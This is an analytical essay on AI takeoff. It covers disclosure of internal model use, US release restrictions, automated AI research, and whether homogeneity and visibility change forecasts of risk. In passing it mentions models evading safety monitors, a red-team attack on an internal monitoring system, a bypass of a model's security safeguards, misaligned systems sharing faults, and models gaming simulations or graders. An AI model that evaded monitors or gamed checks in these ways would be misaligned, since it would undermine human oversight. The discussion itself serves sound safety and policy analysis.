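| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research; the share of the computing used to run models internally that goes to models doing privileged work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they work without human direction for minutes, hours or days; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
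| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors; results of tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

Several of these would help outsiders judge the pace of takeoff as well as its safety. If models worked alone for an hour at a time in January but for a week at a time in June, and the share of changes that humans reviewed fell from 90 per cent to 20, a reader could infer that AI was taking over the research, even if no new model had come out. Test scores would help less. Charnock and colleagues want them reported at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, but acknowledge that the best models may soon get nearly everything right on the suggested tests.

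Disclosure has risks. A company that reveals a large shift of computing power towards its own research may frighten its rivals into making the same shift, and a detailed account of its monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give summaries to the public and details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality. This is sensible, but the public would have to trust others to interpret the most important numbers.

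There is some precedent for giving outsiders access to a developer's internal systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to hosting evaluators from outside organisations. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this.

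So far these are promises, and how much outsiders learn will depend largely on the terms. An evaluator who arrives when a model is nearly ready for customers will see little of its internal use, and one who needs the company's permission to publish may learn a great deal without the public learning anything new. A permanent evaluator could track the rate of progress month by month, which a short visit like the one after the Hugging Face attack does not allow.

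### When governments hold a model back

Governments can also lengthen the release lag. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of new models before release. Thompson overstates the order's effect in thinking that its request for at least 30 days' notice guarantees the public a new minimum wait. The scheme is voluntary, and Anthropic released Fable a week after the order without the review.

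On 12 June, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not tell citizens from foreigners, so it cut off access for everyone. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the order came after Amazon found a way around the safeguards meant to stop the model from finding security flaws. Fable returned on 1 July.

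By then officials had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. It went first to about 20 partners whom the government had cleared one by one, according to *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*, and reached the public in July.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected on 26 June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). When Trump signed the order, Ball had argued that the voluntary scheme would amount to compulsory licensing, and he thought events had proved him right. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. In a passage Willison quotes, he argued that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay hurts. He also argued that investors are not building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies.

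He was therefore objecting to improvised, unpredictable control over release rather than to secrecy. His complaints would apply just as well if the public knew everything about the models it couldn't use. Ball had an interest in the matter, since he had announced about a week earlier that he was joining OpenAI, as Page reported in The Free Press. That doesn't make him wrong about the missing criteria, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy such models, also found that the White House was acting without specific legal authority or concrete thresholds.

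Restricting release does not restrict development. *White House will ad hoc decide who can individually access* points out that OpenAI would keep building its next model on the same schedule, so a two-month approval process would leave the public two months further behind. A companion post, *The once and future Fable 4*, raises the concern that developers may stop offering their best models for release if doing so invites restrictions. Ball's point about revenue is a reason to doubt this, at least while companies still need customers to pay for their training runs.

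### The public, regulators and allies

These interventions let some American officials see more while the public saw less. The government examined Fable and GPT-5.6 closely during the weeks when most people could use neither. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials reportedly told the government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its evaluations around the same time.

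State regulators have a narrower view. Under SB 53 they receive the quarterly summaries in confidence, while the public reports are still required only when a model is released externally. Regulators may learn in general terms that a company considers its internal models safe, but not how capable those models are.

Allied governments are in an even weaker position. The order of 12 June applied to all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. California may pass its reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but foreign governments are not on the list. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, so its access depends on how those agreements define their terms. Thompson recalls a scene from the fictional scenario *AI 2027* in which a leading American company has promised to share its models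 with the institute before deployment. The agreement covers only external deployment, so the British government isn't told about the model that the company is using to build the next one.

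## Can capability keep growing without wide deployment?

Davidson distinguishes between what AI could do and what it actually changes. That leaves open whether AI can keep becoming more capable without changing much in practice. Most people who worry about secret takeoffs assume that it can, but several writers have argued that AI will not become good at running hospitals or farms until it has worked in them. If they are right, no company could get very far ahead in private, at least in general ability.

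### Automated research in a few data centres

Capability could keep growing inside data centres, without wide deployment, if AI systems can do AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives about a 60 per cent chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. He puts the chance at 30 per cent for 2027.

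He relies on many benchmarks together because he thinks each has flaws. One tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, and the best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Their average speedup rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. AI is weaker at fine-tuning other models. By April 2026 the best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent on a test of this, compared with 51 per cent for human researchers.

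Clark doesn't think AI has invented a radically new idea yet, but he thinks it may not need to. Most progress in the field comes from scaling up a system that works, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI that can do this could improve itself without much originality, though more slowly. If no model has trained a successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have some fundamental deficiency.

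None of this work needs a customer, because the code, the experiments and the results are all on the company's own computers. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company goes from fully automating programming to having AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task within a year. The usual argument for such a jump is that automated researchers would discover far more efficient ways to learn, so later systems could master a new field from very few examples.

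Clark's evidence supports the automation of AI research much better than it supports this next step. He also expects slow physical processes, such as drug trials, to delay fast digital work, though that limits AI's effects on the world more than its capabilities.

### Reed's argument from practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that general superintelligence would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep raising its scores on its developer's tests, and so appear to be approaching superintelligence, without getting much better at anything outside the laboratory.

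Reed assumes that AI becomes good at what it practises. If every skill came from one general ability, a model that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam should be close to practising law, and he thinks it isn't. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. He reasons that developers would hardly pay for this if practice at some tasks made models good at the rest.

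Reed's next premise is that the data for practising most tasks does not exist. The internet holds a huge amount of code, which is the finished work of programming, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Training a model on accounts of negotiations teaches it to write accounts of negotiations, much as a chess program trained on commentary instead of games would learn to write commentary. Reed asks readers to imagine how well AI would program if the internet had never existed, and he thinks AI is in that position for most kinds of work.

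He thinks more efficient learning would not help, mainly because even a method that learns a thousand times more from each example learns nothing without examples. He also doubts that algorithms have become much better at learning from little data, since much of the apparent improvement seems to come from better data.

Reed also doesn't think a company could simulate the missing experience. An AI's rising score in a simulated restaurant doesn't show whether it is learning to run restaurants or to exploit the simulation. Reed notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. Some of the information also doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what diners will pay for a dish until a restaurant offers it, and a more intelligent simulator couldn't predict it either. Reed takes this point from the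 economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, who made it about central planning.

Reed concludes that the data must come from using AI throughout the economy, unless AI companies build their own factories and restaurants, which would also be slow and expensive. If so, policy-makers may be focusing too much on internal deployment, and hospitals and manufacturers may have more bargaining power than they realise, because they own records that AI developers need. Reed warns that his claims are bombastic and that his premise about data is partly a guess.

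### Patel's broadly deployed explosion

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had come to a similar view by asking why companies got so little work out of language models. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, blames the models' inability to learn on the job. He compares working with them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then write notes for the next, who has never played either. No set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try.

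He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Copies of one model could then work in every occupation and combine what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it might happen without further progress in algorithms.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that the returns would probably diminish. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. He also expected competitors to copy early versions of the technique, which would keep the first company to succeed from dominating the market.

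By August 2026 he put more weight on the leader's advantage. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* describes a company with the best model that attracts the most valuable work, learns from it and improves further. The two forecasts are compatible if the lead grows at first and shrinks once everyone has enough experience, but until the lead shrinks they have opposite implications for locality.

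Patel also expects developers to release their best models sooner. If models learned mainly from use, a delay as long as the one for Mythos would give months of extra learning to any rival that had already released its model. He also expects AI systems to become less alike, since they would learn from different customers. If he is right, a change in how models learn would both reduce homogeneity and shorten the release lag.

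### Where Reed's answers are weakest

Reed considers whether automated researchers could invent a method of learning on the job so good that their AI would leave the data centre knowing little about restaurants but master them within days. He asks how the researchers could tell good methods from bad ones without testing them on varied real problems. He adds that evolution had such problems to work with when it produced human learning.

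This is his least convincing answer. Researchers could test a learning method on invented games, unfamiliar programming languages and fields of mathematics left out of training. A method that worked on all of these might well work for a new job. The example of evolution is also evidence against his answer, because our ancestors' problems did not include calculus or contract law, and people learn both.

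Patel objects to the same idea for a different reason. He finds it very implausible that automated researchers who lack a child's ability to learn would work out how to build that ability into their successors, when humans have been trying to build it into machines for most of a century. This is a reason for doubt but not a decisive one, because programmers who play chess badly have written programs that play it superbly.

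Reed's reply about efficient learning depends on the relevant data being almost entirely absent. A new employee also starts with no experience of the firm, but usually becomes useful within months. An AI that learned as quickly would need some contact with the real world, but much less than wide deployment. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each takes 2,000 hours of practice, about one working year. Then 10,000 copies could complete the total of two million hours in 200 hours, or a little over eight days. A few cooperative firms in each occupation might be enough.

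The calculation works only where practice can happen in parallel. If a drug trial takes three years, running 10,000 copies of the AI does not produce the result any sooner. Reed's argument is strongest for skills whose consequences arrive late and for skills that depend on how other people react. It is weaker for skills where an AI can try something, see at once whether it worked and try again.

Reed grants that programming is an exception because AI companies are their own customers, but this exception matters a great deal for safety. An AI that can't manage a restaurant could still be dangerous if it were superhuman at programming, AI research and breaking into computers, all of which its developer can let it practise internally. Reed's advice to worry less about internal deployment therefore doesn't follow from his argument, even if he is right that such a system would fall well short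 of general superintelligence.

### Mathematics and the tasks without a checker

Mathematics shows how far AI can advance without customers. Clark's examples from early 2026 were modest. Mathematicians had used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered of some interest. By November, unreleased models had produced OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Models can get almost unlimited practice in mathematics because a program can check whether their proofs are valid.

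This is strong evidence that AI can do original work without wide deployment, but it barely counts against Reed's argument, which is about tasks with no such checker. Clark himself had wondered whether mathematics and computer science might be unusually suited to AI.

AI research seems to belong partly on each side. We can measure whether a program runs faster, but whether a new research question was worth asking is a matter of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor published a summary of the two case studies in August 2026, titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two cases cannot establish much, and later models may do better,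 but the results fit Clark's distinction between engineering, which he thinks AI may already be able to automate entirely, and research, about which he is less sure.

### Limits that better AI would not remove

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people use it, and that adoption takes much longer than invention. They think debates like this one concentrate on the wrong stage. Narayanan's lecture slides of the same name divide the process into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products on it, such as a code editor, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Finally, society adapts, perhaps with software tailored to each person.

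Every stage has its own delays. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on AI's power are similarly external, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They accept that capability may advance quickly while its effects stay slow, so their argument doesn't depend on Reed's claim that capability will stall. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where it drives its own further development.

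Patel says that slow adoption is an excuse for abilities that AI still lacks. Firms hire strangers all the time, and an AI that could learn a job as people do would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all the company's documents in minutes and the company would already know how good the model was. This seems right for jobs that an employer can give to anyone, but it is less persuasive where the law requires a licensed doctor or where somebody must be liable for mistakes.

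Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users were using one on any given day. The distinction also matters to Reed's argument. Hundreds of millions of people already have access to chatbots, but someone who asks for advice about a negotiation rarely comes back to report how it went. Reed thinks AI companies lack this record of outcomes.

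Misuse is an exception to the slow timetable. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. To limit that harm, they put their hopes in stronger defences throughout society, not in slow diffusion.

### How far apart capability and use are in 2026

AI companies have changed how they work much faster than the rest of the economy has.

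| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Daily spending on AI agents by OpenAI's median researcher | Near $0 (February 2026) | About $600 (late August 2026) |

The figures for firms, reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026), come from the same Census question. A firm that uses AI for one small task counts the same as one that uses it for everything, so the figures could miss a large increase in use by firms that had already adopted it.

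Anthropic's figures come from its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads". OpenAI's figures come from a chart that Willison reproduces. Spending on agents rose steeply from late July, when he guesses staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. But spending measures how much researchers use AI, and is weak evidence of how much they get from it.

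AI tools can increase coding activity much more than they increase the amount of software released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The total effect was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, however, the developers started only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software.

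Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a standard production formula with this elasticity and equal weights, raising the AI's contribution by 180 per cent would raise output by about 24 per cent, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. This calculation is an illustration and not their own, but it shows why faster coding soon stops helping if people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it.

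They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Reed would expect this result, since agents can check whether a program runs but not whether anybody wants it. But human developers also often make apps that nobody wants, and users have limited time. Quartz (2026) adds that the study leaves out companies' internal software and covers only the early use of autonomous agents, which became widely available in mid-2025. Some of the missing releases may come later.

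### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without any more researchers or chips. They measure algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement directly, usually by making the next idea harder to find, and also indirectly, by producing more capable AI that helps with research. Progress accelerates by itself if

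direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, better algorithms raise capability one for one, and each 1 per cent of extra capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the growth rate falls unless the company adds people or chips. If each 1 per cent of extra capability sped up research by 0.8 per cent, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise.

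Cunningham and colleagues apply a version of this condition to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They find that the feedback would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, and they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At the index's recent growth of 14 points a year, 9 per cent a point compounds to just over a threefold gain each year, while 15 per cent would give a sevenfold one. The feedback is therefore large but still below the threshold, though they think it has been getting stronger.

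The 9 per cent is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial that Quartz describes, developers who used AI believed they had finished 20 per cent faster when they had taken 19 per cent longer. METR later found some speedup with newer tools but considered the evidence unreliable. The 9 per cent estimate describes research that people still largely direct, while Forethought's roughly even odds of a software explosion apply once AI does all the research, so the two estimates don't conflict.

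Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that produce economic value, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of computing, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles, but further work on the improved process can then save at most another 0.5 units.

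Deployment also matters because revenue from customers pays for chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that explosive growth may require fairly little use of AI outside software research. In their simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and automates 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. This result is much closer to Clark's view than to Reed's, but the model leaves out the shortage of practice data that Reed sees in most jobs, so it can't show that he is wrong.

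### What would settle it

All of these views are compatible with a gap between capability and adoption. People who expect an explosion inside a data centre also expect the economy to lag behind it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that most of the public might not notice at first even if automated research greatly sped up progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gap because institutions change slowly. Patel thinks the gap is partly an illusion, because AI lacks abilities that tests don't measure. Reed can accept the gap in programming and mathematics while predicting that AI will make little progress at other work until companies use it there.

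Faster progress on benchmarks would not show whether capability can keep growing without wide deployment, since most benchmarks use tasks that can be graded without input from customers. Nor would it show that AI was driving its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates.

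A better test would follow a developer that trained several generations of models without any data from customers or paid experts in other trades, and kept the models inside the company. Outside evaluators would give each generation real work it had not practised, such as running a small shop for six months, and judge it by the shop's profits and returning customers. If the latest model did far better than the first model, starting in the opening week, automated research would have produced general ability without wide deployment. If later models were much better at programming and mathematics but ran the shop as badly as the first, and improved only after training on records from real shops, Reed would be largely right. A model that started badly but learned the business within a week would partly support each side, because it would need only a little real-world experience.

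Nobody has run such a test, but the market may provide a rough version. If models come to learn mainly from use, developers that hold back their best systems should fall behind those that release early, even with as much computing power. If the developers that hold back stay ahead, and their models do well at unfamiliar jobs once released, those models probably did not need wide deployment to improve.

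## Do the extra dimensions say anything that continuity, speed and locality do not?

If Patel is right that AI systems will come to learn mainly from use, that change alone would shift homogeneity, visibility and deployment together, and probably speed and locality too. Dimensions that shift together may describe the same thing. Hanson complained that inventing abstractions is too easy, and a little probability theory makes his complaint precise enough to check.

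### A test for a new dimension

Let X stand for a complete description of a takeoff's continuity, speed and locality, D for a proposed extra dimension, and Y for an outcome people care about, such as losing control of AI. D adds information about Y if, for at least some values of D,

P(Y | X, D) ≠ P(Y | X)

The left-hand side is the probability of the outcome for a forecaster who knows continuity, speed, locality and D, and the right-hand side is the probability for one who knows only the first three. If the two are always equal, learning D never changes the forecast.

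A proposed dimension has to do more than vary while continuity, speed and locality stay fixed, since the programming language that developers use can do that too. It also has to be more than a useful label. "Foom" is a handy word for a fast takeoff in which one project leaves the rest behind, but someone who already knows the speed and the size of the lead learns nothing from it.

The result also depends on the choice of Y. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says he cares about speed because a faster takeoff probably leaves people less time to respond to warnings and to do alignment work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and because it tends to leave power in fewer hands. These outcomes are natural choices for Y, and a dimension that improves forecasts of them deserves attention for the same reasons speed does.

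X has to be as detailed as possible. If a forecaster writes only "multipolar", the number of companies adds information only because the description of locality was too vague.

Nobody has the data to estimate these probabilities for a real takeoff, so the test relies on reasoning, with invented numbers where they help.

### Whether locality already settles similarity

The earlier example had five level companies, each with a 10 per cent chance of a misaligned system. We can add that progress stays on trend and takeoff lasts two years. The chance that at least three systems are misaligned was about 0.9 per cent if the systems were independent and 10 per cent if they were copies. A forecaster who knows X and thinks the two cases equally likely would estimate 5.4 per cent. Learning how similar the systems are would move that estimate to 0.9 or 10 per cent, so homogeneity passes the test.

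Similarity doesn't pass the test for every outcome, since the expected number of misaligned systems is the same whether they are copies or independent. It also matters less to someone who is nearly certain how alignment will turn out. If each system has a 99 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five are is 95 per cent for independent systems and 99 per cent for copies. The difference is widest when each system's chance is about 67 per cent, which gives 13.5 per cent for independent systems and 67 per cent for copies.

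If D is too close to Y, it will pass trivially. Hubinger cared most about whether systems are alike in their alignment, but knowing that already reveals much of the outcome. Shared weights and training data are fairer choices for D, because an inspector could check for them without knowing whether any of the systems is aligned.

One could object that locality already determines similarity, because one project will have one kind of system and many projects will have many kinds. When Shah raised the question, Hubinger replied that one organisation could produce many different AI systems.

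This reply shows that a unipolar takeoff can be heterogeneous, but Hubinger's own argument about the cost of training suggests that it probably won't be. A forecaster who heard that one project was far ahead could then guess that its systems were alike, and would learn little more from the homogeneity dimension.

Homogeneity would still matter where the developer had a choice. Suppose the company wants a second AI to check the first one's work, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. The chance that both are misaligned is 1 per cent if the company trains the checker separately and the faults are independent, but 10 per cent if the checker is a copy. Continuity, speed and locality could be the same in both cases.

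Locality is even less informative about how similar the AI systems are when there are several projects. Five equally advanced companies might all fine-tune the same open weights or each train their own model, and the studies of shared errors suggest that even separately trained models often make the same mistakes. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to how many independent chances there are of getting alignment right.

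Homogeneity adds something to continuity, speed and locality because similar systems can share faults, and shared faults can change the outcome even when the size of the lead stays the same. Yudkowsky's point that similar systems can exchange improvements is not a further reason to add homogeneity, because those exchanges matter only through the size of the lead, which the other three dimensions already cover.

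Warnings are a less clear case. In terms of the test, Shah thinks that once you know how continuous takeoff is, knowing how similar the AIs are hardly changes the chance of a warning, except for warnings in which one AI exposes another. Hubinger thinks it changes that chance a great deal. So they could agree that homogeneity adds information about shared faults but disagree about whether it adds any about warnings.

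### Whether visibility describes the takeoff or its audience

The obvious objection to treating visibility as a dimension of takeoff is that it describes observers rather than the takeoff itself. An eclipse lasts just as long whether or not astronomers predicted it, and the same might be true of a two-year takeoff.

But people who can observe a takeoff can act on it. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo expects that if AGI is trained in secret, a few dozen people inside the company would have to work out whether its latest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and selected government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. This second group would also decide what the AI should do if its owners became corrupt, and whose side it should take in a conflict between the company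 and the government. Kokotajlo thinks openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to studying the models and the arguments for their safety.

Suppose a system has a dangerous fault and each reviewer independently has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of 30 reviewers finds it is 45 per cent. With 300 reviewers, the low end of Kokotajlo's range, it is 99.8 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers use similar methods and miss similar things. The same few people would still make the decisions, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. But the chance of finding the fault could differ greatly between two takeoffs with the same continuity, speed and locality, so visibility adds information that those three dimensions do not.

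Only the effects of visibility that leave speed and locality unchanged count towards this. For example, outsiders might find faults, strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, or prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. If a government learns of a takeoff and slows it down, that effect doesn't count, because speed is already part of X. Visibility is more useful to a forecaster at the start of a takeoff, who doesn't yet know how long it will last, because it also helps to predict the speed.

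Visibility can also have opposite effects depending on who is informed, since a rival may race harder while a legislature may demand safeguards. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. According to Kokotajlo, Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he feared it would make rivals race harder, but he changed his mind when he concluded that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. If he is wrong about that, more visibility could make the outcome worse. Visibility would change the forecast in either case, but a single scale from hidden to open wouldn't show whether the change was for better or worse.

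Visibility has a further use for outsiders, who don't observe X directly. Steady progress inside a company can reach the public in large steps, as the release-lag example showed, so an outsider who sees a sudden improvement can't tell whether capability jumped or the company waited to release it. Kokotajlo guesses that developers typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists, which is between an eighth and three-eighths of a two-year takeoff. A company could also have a large lead that nobody outside knows about. Even if visibility has no effect on the takeoff itself, outsiders need some idea of it to judge how far to trust their estimates of continuity, speed and locality.

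### Asking the same three questions about capability and impact

Davidson distinguishes capability from impact, and each can take off. Continuity, speed and locality apply to both takeoffs, and can differ between them.

For speed, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates about three years for capability and ten for impact. For continuity, the contrast comes from Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence. In her fast scenario, AI's cognitive abilities would rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, unlike physical technology. She thinks a graph of physical technology better shows how takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies. The entries for locality are only illustrative.

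| | Capability: what AI could do | Impact: what AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Rapid but smooth growth | Little change in physical technology at first, then centuries of progress within months or even days |
| Speed | About 3 years, from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | About 10 years, from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, if AI is aligned |
| Locality | One company's best model is far ahead of its rivals' | Thousands of firms use good models, and none gains a large advantage |

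Anyone who calls a takeoff fast, continuous or local therefore has to say what they are measuring. But that choice doesn't add a fourth dimension to speed, continuity and locality.

The table leaves out the delay between the columns, which can postpone impact takeoff without changing its length. Suppose AI could readily do every cognitive task by 2033, but its use grew from 20 per cent of those tasks to nearly all of them only between 2040 and 2043. For the seven years before 2040, AI would be doing less than a fifth of the tasks it could do, and its developer or a misaligned system could use the spare ability for something else. This delay can change the outcome even when every entry in the table stays the same, so there is a stronger case for calling it a new dimension than there is for the distinction itself.

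There could also be more than two columns, with separate ones for AI research and development and for military power. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson's median is five years for AI research and development tasks and three for the economy as a whole. He expects AI research and development to be easier to automate, so AI reaches 20 per cent of its tasks sooner and the count of years starts earlier.

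Davidson thought impact was probably more important than capability, but he concentrated on capability because fewer things affect it and it's easier to forecast. The better choice depends on which outcome someone is worried about. Someone worried about unemployment needs to know what AI is doing, while someone who fears a coup by a company's executives needs to know what AI could do for those executives.

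Even the boundary between the columns is partly a matter of definition. A reader of Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* argued that people would hand over nearly all AI research only if they trusted the systems, so the last thing AI learns may be to produce work that nobody feels the need to review. Davidson replied that if a lack of trust were the only obstacle, he could still count the AI as able to automate the research. By his definition, distrust delays AI's impact but doesn't change its capability. If capability included trustworthiness, the same events would count as a slower capabilities takeoff.

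### How the dimensions depend on one another

Secrecy helps one project stay ahead, because rivals can't copy what they don't know about. So secret takeoffs might end badly more often even if visibility adds no information beyond whether one project is ahead. Suppose that one project pulls ahead in 70 per cent of secret takeoffs and 30 per cent of open ones, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one project is ahead and 10 per cent if none is. The overall risk is then 17 per cent for secret takeoffs and 13 per cent for open ones. But a forecaster who already knows whether one project is ahead would put the risk at 20 or 10 per cent whether or not the takeoff was secret. Visibility would add information if, for example, the risk with one project ahead were 25 per cent in secret takeoffs and 15 per cent in open ones.

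A group that models the arguments about AI risk has mapped how continuity, speed and locality are linked. In their map, a jump in capability around human level makes it highly likely that one project will lead at first. Speed affects locality only indirectly, by influencing whether laggards can catch up by imitation, whether developers keep their innovations secret, and whether the leader absorbs or eliminates its rivals. But an intelligence explosion might speed up every project equally and leave nobody ahead.

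The map also includes how easily AI systems can trade knowledge and improvements to their code, which is close to homogeneity. Like secrecy, this appears as an influence on locality. But this part of the map is about what makes AI concentrated or widely distributed, so it doesn't show whether homogeneity and visibility are redundant or also affect the outcome in other ways. One could test this by adding a direct link, such as one from shared training data to shared faults, and seeing how much the forecast changes.

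The links in the map represent evidence as well as causes. For example, a forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon is evidence that few breakthroughs remain, but the forecast doesn't reduce their number.

The difference matters for policy. Suppose a very secretive company turns out to have no lead. An observer might infer that its rivals are unusually strong or have good spies, and so might raise the estimated risk. Secrecy would then pass the test even if it did no harm, and forcing the company to publish might make nobody safer. A government considering a disclosure rule needs to know what would happen if it changed visibility, which is harder to establish than what visibility is evidence of.

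These links make some combinations of dimensions more likely than others. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company whose AI greatly speeds up research has reasons to keep it private, so very fast takeoffs are more likely to be hidden and to have one clear leader. If Reed is right that AI needs practice throughout the economy, takeoff should instead be slower, more visible and more widely shared, because hospitals and factories would control some of the experience that developers need. In an AI Futures Project footnote, Kokotajlo similarly says a training method that learned from millions of customers would be hard to conceal.

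Deployment can also make takeoff faster, depending on where it happens. In the best-guess scenario of Davidson's model, AI takes about 12 years to go from 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks if human investment alone drives progress, and about five if AI also contributes to research and the wider economy. A developer that uses its own AI for research may therefore shorten takeoff, but takeoff would take longer if AI had to be deployed in every other industry.

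Speed is also tied to when AI arrives. When Davidson held the difficulty of full automation fixed in his model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years, because a shorter takeoff leaves less time for weaker AI to help with research. In a comparison between a fast and a slow takeoff, some apparent effects of speed may therefore come from having more or less time to prepare beforehand.

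### The price of another dimension

Each additional yes-or-no dimension doubles the number of scenarios, so *n* dimensions give 2ⁿ. The usual three give eight, and adding homogeneity and visibility makes 32. If all 28 answers to the LessWrong poll were yes-or-no dimensions, they would give more than 268 million scenarios.

Extra dimensions also increase the number of probabilities a forecaster has to estimate. Because the dimensions aren't independent, covering 32 scenarios takes 31 separate probabilities, and the last follows from the rest. If the dimensions were independent, five would be enough.

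Passing the test isn't enough to justify adding a dimension, because almost any fact about the world slightly changes some forecast. Risk awareness and competitive pressure, two of the minor candidates, would probably pass for many outcomes. A stricter requirement is that different values of the dimension lead somebody to act differently.

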